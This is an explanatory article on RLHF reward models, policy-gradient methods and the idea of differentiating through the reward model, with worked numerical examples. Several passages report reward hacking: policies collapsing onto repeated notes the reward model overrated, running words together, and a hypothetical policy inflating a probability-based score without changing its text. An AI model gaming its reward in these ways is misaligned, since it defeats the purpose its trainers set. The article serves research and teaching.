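# What reward models take as input in RLHF, and whether a differentiable reward could replace reinforcement learning

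## How a reward model is built and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever assigns probabilities to actions. Here the actions are pieces of text.

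The reward model usually receives finished text and returns one number. To produce that text, the policy assigns a probability at every step to each word it might produce next. The reward model is also a neural network, so its derivative gives the direction in which a small change to its input would raise the score. This raises the question of why developers don't feed the policy's probabilities into the reward model and train the policy with the resulting derivative. Some researchers defend scoring text and using reinforcement learning. Others differentiate through the reward model, and a third group drops the separate reward model and trains on the preferences directly. The dispute depends on technical details, starting with how a language model chooses each word.

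### From logits to a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on human choices, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the network outputs one real number, a logit, for each of them. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

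$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at a temperature of 1, and 0.771, 0.185 and 0.044 at 0.7. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for tasks in which GPT-2 continued a passage in a given style.

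A program must still pick one token. Usually it picks at random by generating a number $u$ between 0 and 1, then taking the first token if $u$ is below 0.665, the second if $u$ is between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third otherwise. It can also take the most likely token every time. Either way, it appends the token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products become tiny, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −2.41.

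The chain of derivatives breaks at the pick. Suppose $u$ is 0.5, so the first token is picked. Raising the second token's logit by 0.01 moves the boundary down slightly from 0.665, but 0.5 still lies below it. The token, the text and the score stay the same, so the derivative of the score with respect to that logit is zero. A change large enough to move the boundary past 0.5 would switch the token abruptly, and the derivative doesn't exist at that jump. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, multiplies the derivatives along the path from the final score back to each weight, so a zero at the pick makes the whole product zero, however smooth the reward model is.

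The probability of the sampled token is still differentiable with respect to the policy's weights. A program can therefore compute how to change those weights to make a response the policy has already produced more or less likely. Policy gradients, the family of algorithms that RLHF ordinarily uses, rely on this.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers, using feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon,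 Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions. The system in the 2022 paper, InstructGPT, established the order of steps that later accounts treat as standard.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write demonstrations of good responses, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to predict those demonstrations token by token. The resulting model supplies the initial weights for both the policy and the reward model. A frozen copy serves as the reference model for measuring how far the policy drifts in later steps.

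Labelers next ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeler who reads a prompt once produces many comparisons. Labelers ranked responses instead of marking them out of ten because Ziegler and colleagues had found early on that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. Their tests on synthetic tasks also showed that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. The labelers judge only the text, so the resulting records don't include the probability the policy assigned to any word.

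These judgments are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Judgments can also differ from what the researchers wanted. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labelers who were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the trained model learned to mostly copy. A reward model's score therefore predicts what a particular group of people would choose under particular instructions, which may not match the quality of the response.

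### The reward model and its loss

The standard reward model is a language model with a different last layer. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, converts the text at each position into a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. In the GPT-2 version that Ziegler and colleagues used, that vector has 1,280 entries, and a final "unembedding" layer maps it to 50,257 logits. To make a reward model, developers replace the unembedding layer with a single linear layer, with random initial weights, that maps the vector to one number. The layers below it keep what they learned from pretraining and fine-tuning. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the most common implementation.

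The network takes in the prompt and the response together, and the linear layer can produce a number at every position. Implementations usually keep only the number at the last real token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that position's hidden state depends on the entire response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilds the summarization system of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch, gives an example. The numbers for one response start at −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85 and finish at −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. The response's score is 0.65, the value at the token that marks the end of the text. Training applied the loss at that token alone, so the earlier values have no defined meaning. If a response reaches the length limit without an end token, the reward model has no valid score for it, so the system assigns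 a fixed −1. The strength of the experimental evidence for these choices varies.

To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 for contests between pairs. Each response has a score $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

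Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts the odds of a win. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeler actually chose, $y_w$, over the one that lost, $y_l$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the reward model predicts a 69% chance that the labeler chose the first. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, if the labeler did choose the first, and $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, if the labeler chose the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a label that contradicts the prediction moves the scores more than twice as far. Training repeats this over the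 whole dataset, usually for a single pass, since further passes tend to overfit.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which was convenient for the reinforcement learning that followed.

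Small changes to the loss, or to how pairs are grouped in training, can handle particular problems in the data. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the predicted chance from 69% to 67%. More usefully, it prevents one mistaken label from producing an enormous loss when the scores are far apart. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because the same response appeared in many pairs. They put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step instead, and accuracy on held-out data improved.

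Reward models predict human choices with moderate accuracy. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters agreed with held-out human choices 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Disagreement among the labelers accounts for some of the shortfall. Training still optimizes the policy heavily for a score that mispredicts close to a third of the comparisons.

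### Optimizing the policy

The last step generates new responses and uses the reward model in place of human judges. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues drew on 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The objective, for policy $\pi$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

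The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so implementations estimate the divergence from the responses they sample. Each one earns

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

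Suppose the response that scored 1.2 has a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −26 under the reference model, so training has made it about 400 times more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30 and the response's final reward is 0.90. If both models consider the response that scored 0.4 equally likely, its reward stays at 0.4. If the first response's log-probability gap were 16 instead of 6, its penalty would be 0.80 and the two responses would receive the same reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how code applies the penalty to each token, based on that token's log-probability difference, and adds the reward model's score at the end of the completion.

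All of the language-model work above maximizes $R$ with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples a batch of responses, computes $R$ for each, raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than a separate network had predicted, lowers the probability of the others, and limits how far any one update can move the policy. It uses the reward model's score only as a number and doesn't need the score's derivative with respect to the text, so it works even though derivatives can't pass through the sampling step.

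Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It rewards variety, which deters the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy from producing text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores may mean little. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues illustrate this second danger. Their KL divergences were unusually large, around 50 and 85, and their total reward went up, but a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had started running words together without spaces.

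A bug at OpenAI in 2019 accidentally separated the effects of the score and the KL penalty. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would ordinarily have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two errors apparently canceled for the penalty but not for the score, because the model kept writing natural language while being trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight, while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to write sexually explicit text.

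When the parts work as intended, the gains can be large. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times its size, trained only with supervised learning, to the references 43% of the time.

### Learned rewards beside checked rewards

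Reward models are no longer as central as they were in 2022. For many tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a reply with the known sum of the primes below 20, which is 77, or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards uses the same algorithms as RLHF but needs no learned score. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes in 2024 added a round of training on automatically checked problems after training on preferences, and in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems the centerpiece. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert said that reward models still exist but are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning.

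Reward models are still in use. According to Lambert, the final stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined checked reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences, and he writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF. Timbers observed in the same conversation that after R1 most leading recipes dropped direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and instead incorporated preferences through the reward in the reinforcement-learning stage. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course calls the clean division between learned and checked rewards a teaching device that is rare in practice. This evidence is incomplete because the companies with the most complex models do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders rely mostly on the technical reports of open-weight models.

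Some rewards combine a learned model with tests that pass or fail. These tests have no useful derivative, so differentiating the reward could replace reinforcement learning only for the learned part.

Several 2026 recipes use probabilities more directly. They train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then merge them into one. The merged model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward those of the relevant specialist. Lambert and Timbers trace the method to Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026, with DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scaling it up to more than ten specialists. The specialists still go through reinforcement learning first.

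### Where log-probabilities can enter

In RLHF proper, log-probabilities can enter at four places, and they do not always belong to the same model.

1. The reward model's input normally contains none. It consists of token numbers, and the first layer looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each. A developer could instead supply a soft token, the average of all the embeddings weighted by the policy's probabilities. In the toy vocabulary that would be 0.665 of the first embedding plus 0.245 of the second plus 0.090 of the third. This mixture changes smoothly with the logits, so a derivative can pass from the score back to the policy.

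2. The KL penalty already contains log-probabilities, those of the policy and of the reference model for the tokens that the policy sampled. Standard RLHF thus does use the policy's probabilities in computing the reward. It combines them with the score outside the reward model, which never receives them.

3. An implicit reward consists of nothing else. Direct preference optimization defines the score of a response as $\beta\,[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ and puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss. The expression is the one from the KL penalty with its role reversed: the 0.30 that counted against a response in the example above is here the response's score.

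4. The preference label can hold a probability when a language model does the judging, and this probability is the judge's, not the policy's. A program can record the verdict the judge writes, or it can record that the judge gave 70% to the first response and 30% to the second. The loss accepts both. Christiano and colleagues already stored each label as a distribution over the two clips, half and half when a person called a tie. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a label of 70% gives a loss of 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 1.17, or about 0.61.

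## The case for scoring decoded text and using policy gradients

Picking a token blocks the derivative of any single response's score, but the average score over all the responses the policy might write still has a derivative. If the policy becomes slightly more likely to give a good response, the average rises slightly, even though the words of that response stay the same. Policy gradients estimate the derivative of this average. Their main advantage is that they require little of the scorer.

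### From the expected reward to an update

Let $J(\theta)$ be the average score on a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. It equals the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its score. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

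The middle step uses the rule that the derivative of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's derivative divided by the quantity. This turns a sum over all possible text, which is too large to compute, into an average over the policy's own responses, which can be estimated by sampling. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the update multiplies the derivative of each token's log-probability by the same score. Lambert gives the derivation for reinforcement learning in general.

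Suppose each response is one token from the three-token vocabulary, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and scores 0.4, 1.2 and 0. The average score is 0.560, and its derivative with respect to the second token's logit is 0.245 × (1.2 − 0.560), or 0.157. To estimate this derivative from a single draw, a program multiplies the drawn token's score by the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the same logit. That second derivative is 0.755 if the program drew the second token and −0.245 if it drew another. The estimate is therefore −0.098 for the first token, 0.906 for the second and 0 for the third. None of these is close to 0.157, but their average, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, equals the derivative of the average score, which means the estimate is unbiased.

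The policy gradient estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the average score of text sampled from the policy. If the reward model's scores don't match what people want, the estimate inherits that error. A method that feeds the reward model a mixture of tokens computes the derivative of the mixture's score, which may not change in step with the score of real text.

The score enters the policy gradient formula only as a multiplier, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number. A program can run unit tests on code and return 1 or 0. A person could type in a rating, though too slowly for a full training run. The scorer can also be a language model from another family with a different vocabulary. If the policy splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful" while the reward model splits it into "unhelp" and "ful", a program can join the policy's tokens into text and split it again for the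 reward model. The policy's log-probabilities can't be converted this way, because they belong to tokens that the reward model doesn't use.

### Why the reward model's input is text

The formula explains why the scorer doesn't need probabilities, but it could still be given them, for instance as a log-probability alongside each token. There are three arguments against this. The facts behind them appear in the literature, but the arguments are mostly reconstructions, since standard accounts describe text input without explaining why it is preferable to this alternative.

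The labels record people's judgments of text, and Lambert's RLHF Book describes the training data as preferences between pieces of text. A developer could add log-probabilities to old comparisons by running the responses through a language model, but the labelers never saw those numbers, so a reward model could learn only indirect associations between them and the preferences. For example, if labelers preferred fluent answers and language models assign fluent answers high probability, the reward model might learn to reward high probability itself. Stiennon and colleagues gave concern about unfamiliar text as a reason for the KL penalty. The same concern may apply to unfamiliar probabilities, though this is an inference.

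A text's log-probability also depends on the model that computes it. In the earlier example, one response had a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −26 under the reference model. A preference dataset may contain responses from several models and from people, so a developer would have to decide which model's probabilities to record. Training would then change the policy's probabilities at every step, so the reward model would receive different inputs for the same text. Lambert explains that even with identical weights, the software that generates responses and the software that trains the policy can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they use different numerical precision and divide the computation differently. He raises this as an engineering problem for policy gradients, but it would also make a score based on probabilities depend on which software computed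 them.

The third argument is that a policy could manipulate a scorer that uses its token probabilities. Suppose the scorer adds a bonus equal to the probability the policy gave the token. If users always receive the most likely token, raising that token's probability from 0.665 to 0.95 increases the score by 0.285 without changing what they read.

With random sampling, the bonus also changes the text for the worse. Without the bonus, the derivatives of the average score with respect to the three logits are −0.106, 0.157 and −0.050, so training moves probability toward the second token, which has the best score. With the bonus, they become 0.100, 0.027 and −0.126, and the first token's logit rises fastest because that token was already the most likely. A learned reward model would rarely contain so crude a bonus, but any general tendency to reward confidence would push training in the same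 direction. This argument is also a reconstruction, and its strength depends on what the reward model learns from the probabilities.

### When the score depends on the policy

The derivatives with the bonus require a formula that ordinary policy gradients omit. The usual derivation treats the score of a given response as fixed. If the score also changes with the policy's weights, the product rule adds a term:

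$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\,\big]$$

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the first part captures how the weights change which responses appear, and the second captures how the weights change the value of a response that has already appeared. In the bonus example, leaving out the second part would halve the bonus's effect, and the update would follow the gradient of a different objective.

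The KL penalty is a harmless exception to this rule. It makes each response's reward depend on the policy's log-probability, which adds $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the gradient. That average is the derivative of the sum of all response probabilities, which is always one, so the added term is zero. Standard RLHF can therefore treat the penalty on each sampled response as a constant and still get the right gradient on average. With a reward model that processes log-probabilities through its own layers, the added term isn't guaranteed to be zero.

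Computing the extra term requires the derivative of the reward model's output with respect to its input log-probabilities. This is feasible because the gradient doesn't pass through the choice of token. But the scorer must then be differentiable in those inputs, which rules out a human rater who considers the probabilities or a program that applies a cutoff to them.

Researchers sometimes deliberately make the reward depend on the policy. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to grade responses with a single digit. Their method averages the possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a model that gives 70% to a 4 and 30% to a 5 predicts 4.3. The reward subtracts the squared difference between this prediction and the known correct grade, which is 0.49 if the correct grade is 5. Policy gradients train the reasoning the model writes before the grade,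 and ordinary backpropagation trains the grade. On Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the correlation with the correct grades rose by 8.4 points over a baseline trained only with supervised learning. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) also uses both methods, with a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the right answer after writing out its reasoning.

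In both cases, a known answer determines which probabilities deserve reward, so becoming more confident in a wrong grade lowers the score. Preference data for open-ended writing contains no correct probability for any word. If a reward model learned to score confidence highly, nothing comparable would counteract it. The argument from manipulation therefore applies much more to ordinary RLHF than to tasks with known answers.

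### The price of using only a number

The policy gradient's main weakness is variance. In the three-token example, the single-draw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.43 around a true value of 0.157, so many updates have the wrong sign. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the score, a number that doesn't depend on the response drawn. Subtracting the average score of 0.560 changes the three possible estimates from −0.098, 0.906 and 0 to 0.039, 0.483 and 0.137. Their expected value is still 0.157, but the standard deviation falls to 0.19 and all three have the right sign.

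Long responses make credit assignment harder. If a 300-token answer contains one false sentence and receives a low score, the update can lower the probability of all 300 tokens. Training can separate the false sentence from the text around it only by comparing many responses. The reward model's derivative might help locate the false sentence, but policy gradients do not use it.

A low-variance gradient estimate doesn't help if the true gradient is close to zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a policy's responses all receive similar scores, the objective is nearly flat, however accurate the reward model is. The three-token example suggests why, since each logit's derivative is the token's probability times the gap between its score and the average. Much better responses that the policy almost never produces and likely responses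 with scores close to the average both add little to the gradient. An exact derivative of the same objective would be just as small.

Policy-gradient algorithms differ largely in how they choose the baseline and limit the size of an update. REINFORCE, the basic version, which Williams published in 1992, often uses a running average of past rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four responses score 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0.4 and an advantage (reward minus baseline) of 0.8. The remaining advantages are 0.27, −0.27 and −0.8.

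PPO's baseline comes from a separate prediction network, the value network, and differs from token to token. Because PPO takes several steps on each batch of responses, it tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated it. Once that ratio passes a limit in the favored direction, commonly 1.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases, PPO stops pushing it further.

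Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's limit but drops the value network. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the same four responses advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Lambert points out that this division favors prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1.0 when half are correct. The larger advantage may help the policy learn from its rare successes on hard problems, but the division also gives those prompts more weight than the original objective does.

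### Whether a pretrained policy needs more than REINFORCE

The strongest reply to the worry about variance came from Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024). In *Back to Basics*, they argued that researchers had carried PPO's safeguards over from problems where an agent starts from random weights. Studies between 2016 and 2022 had reported that REINFORCE struggled with language, where each step has tens of thousands of possible tokens, but Ahmadian and colleagues said those studies had started from weak models. A pretrained and fine-tuned policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so most tokens hardly matter.

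Ahmadian and colleagues measured how a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens distributes probability over its next token. After the first token of a response, the model gave about 60% of its probability to the most likely choice and more than 90% to the top 16. They then removed PPO's safeguards one at a time, using Llama-7B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data. PPO reached a higher reward when it relied less on the value network's predictions, which reduce variance but can introduce bias, and more on the reward actually received. PPO's limit on the probability ratio took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm.

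The researchers also questioned treating every token as a separate action. The reward model scores only the finished response, and the result of appending a token is certain, so they treated the whole response as one action. Their main experiment compared methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, with Pythia-6.9B for both tasks and Llama-7B for dialogue alone. Within each comparison, every method that used a reward model used the same one. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to the original ones in the datasets.

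| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
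| Direct preference optimization | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, and RLOO did better still. The gap on Llama may overstate PPO's weakness, because PPO's responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that the run had converged on very short answers. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. For dialogue, the judge was instructed to compare responses only on helpfulness, although the dataset also covers harmlessness. Plain REINFORCE also did worse than direct preference optimization on both dialogue tests. The case for simple methods is stronger for RLOO, though it has to generate more responses per prompt to reduce variance.

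Later stages of training could still expose problems that these runs missed. The researchers didn't study overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the text stops improving or falls. When they added random noise to the scores, RLOO lost less reward than fine-tuning on only the best response. That method discards the other sampled responses, so it suffers more when the scorer picks the wrong one.

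The results support the limited claim that the variance of a simple policy gradient need not prevent useful training from a strong starting point. The experiment didn't test differentiating through the reward model, so it doesn't show whether that would work better.

### Policy gradients in 2025 and 2026

PPO dominated early RLHF work, and GRPO became popular with reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. Ivison's (2025) University of Washington lecture, *“Modern” RL for LMs: Scaling REINFORCE for the LM era*, listed DAPO, CISPO and GSPO among the current techniques. All three are policy-gradient methods, and their changes mostly concern long responses and unstable probability ratios.

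DAPO gives every generated token equal weight in the loss, so a long response counts for more than a short one. It also raises the upper limit on the probability ratio, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens to become likely. CISPO caps the ratio's effect on the update but keeps every token in the update. Keeping them all can matter for a rare token that begins an important step of reasoning, since PPO may stop training on that token after a small change in its probability. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response. In *Q&A 1*, Lambert (2026) considers it natural to use a single advantage for the whole response when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

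GSPO and CISPO came from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Lambert reports that per-token ratios are often numerically unstable in such models. He also describes a move away from the KL penalty, which many adaptations for reasoning turn off. These accounts come from a textbook writer and a lecturer, and they can't cover the largest companies' unpublished training methods.

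Modern training also makes it harder to keep policy gradients unbiased. Generating long responses is slow, so developers have one group of processors generate responses while another updates the policy. As a result, the responses often come from slightly outdated weights. Differences between the generation and training software add to the mismatch. A common correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training software to its probability in the generation software, and caps the ratio so that rare tokens don't dominate. The cap makes training more stable but adds a little bias. Lambert lists six open-source training frameworks that have adopted the correction, one of which sets the cap at 2.

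A newer correction, score centering, uses still more of the policy's probabilities. Even when every response gets the same reward, training on outdated or mismatched samples pushes the weights in a consistent direction. Score centering estimates that push and subtracts it. The exact calculation would require the generation software's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so the software stores probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Lambert writes that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using the method. The stored probabilities change how a score affects the update, but the scorer still receives ordinary text.

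## The case for differentiating through the reward model

Policy gradients need only the reward model's score, but one backward pass through the model also gives the derivative of that score with respect to the embedding of every token in the response. A program can use these derivatives to estimate how the score would change if any one token were replaced with any other. For a 300-token response and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about 15 million estimates. The main dispute is whether these estimates are accurate enough to train on.

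The writer Gwern thought that ignoring the reward model's gradients was wasteful. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he argues that the whole point of preference learning is to build a differentiable stand-in for a human judge. Developers collect thousands of ratings to train that stand-in, then treat it as a black box and let PPO search for high scores by trial and error. Havrylov and Titov (2017) had already made a similar point about two neural networks learning to communicate, writing in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* that a sender trained with REINFORCE "would underuse available information" when the network receiving its messages is differentiable.

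### Gwern's music experiment

Gwern reached this view after a failed attempt to use PPO. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he adapted the code OpenAI had released with Ziegler and colleagues' work. His policy was a small GPT-2 he had trained on Irish folk tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. In each round he trained a reward model on his own comparisons, ran PPO against it, then listened to pairs of new tunes and rated them. Over about 23 rounds, he spent more than 40 hours rating 7,429 pairs, a slightly inflated count because he recorded each tie as two comparisons.

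The runs kept collapsing because PPO would find a pattern the reward model scored highly, often one note or a short phrase repeated for the whole tune, and the policy would write little else. Gwern marked such tunes as losers and retrained the reward model, but the next run collapsed onto a different pattern. A stronger KL penalty delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In a final blind test, he preferred the tuned model's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten, so the test gives no sign of improvement.

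This result doesn't show that backpropagation would have worked better, because a reward model that gives high scores to a single repeated note would push any method that optimizes it toward bad music. Gwern thinks the most likely cause is that he had too few ratings, since some of the tasks in Ziegler and colleagues' work needed up to 60,000. He also compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI compared different continuations of the same opening, which makes each rating more informative.

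Gwern accepts that gradient ascent might find such flaws too, but he claims it would find them faster. A PPO run took up to a day and usually exposed one flaw. Using gradient ascent to improve 11 random sequences in parallel would probably expose several, and he could rate all the sequences before retraining the reward model.

### Optimizing the text instead of the policy

Gwern proposed searching for better text without a policy. A program converts a tune into a sequence of embeddings, computes the derivative of the reward model's score with respect to each one, and moves each embedding a small step in the direction that raises the score. It repeats this update many times, keeping the reward model's weights fixed. Researchers had long used the same procedure on images, for example to find the picture that a classifier scores as most doglike.

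The program then converts the embeddings back into tokens and adds the improved tunes to the dataset. People rate some of them, and the reward model trains on the new ratings. If developers want a policy that can write tunes quickly, they can train one to imitate the improved dataset by next-token prediction. The policy learns only by imitation, so no derivative has to pass through its choice of token. Gwern also expected better revisions, because each step can change the whole tune, whereas a policy writes from left to right and can't go back.

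Gwern concedes that the optimized embeddings may not correspond to any sensible text. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the first step of gradient ascent moves away from those points. To recover text, a program has to replace each optimized embedding with a nearby real one, and the resulting text may lose the gain in score or make no sense. He cites earlier attempts to optimize inputs to the language models BERT and T5 that ran into this problem. He adds that tokens can lie too far apart for an optimizer to move between them by following the gradient.

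### Expected embeddings

Other methods keep the policy and use the derivative to train it. They also restrict the reward model's input to mixtures of real tokens. The simplest is the soft token described earlier, also called the expected embedding. If the policy gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the reward model's embedding for that token is $E_i$, the reward model receives

$$\bar e = \sum_i p_i E_i$$

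Each step from the policy's weights to the score is now smooth, so backpropagation can run the whole way.

This gradient closely resembles the one that policy gradients estimate. For a one-token response, the derivative of the true average score with respect to logit $z_i$ is the token's probability times the gap between its score $r_i$ and the average score $\bar r$. The expected embedding gives the same expression with a different gap:

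$$\text{true: } p_i\,(r_i-\bar r) \qquad\qquad \text{expected embedding: } p_i\,\nabla R(\bar e)\cdot(E_i-\bar e)$$

The second expression predicts the gap without using token $i$'s actual score, by extending a straight line from the mixture to the token's embedding with the reward model's slope at the mixture. The two gradients are equal if the reward model is linear in the embedding. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding result for the straight-through estimator, which passes the derivative back in a slightly different way. Its gradient has the form of a REINFORCE gradient, but with the scores that a linear approximation of the reward model would give. Differentiating through the reward model therefore replaces sampled scores with predicted ones, so how well it works depends on how accurate the predictions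 are.

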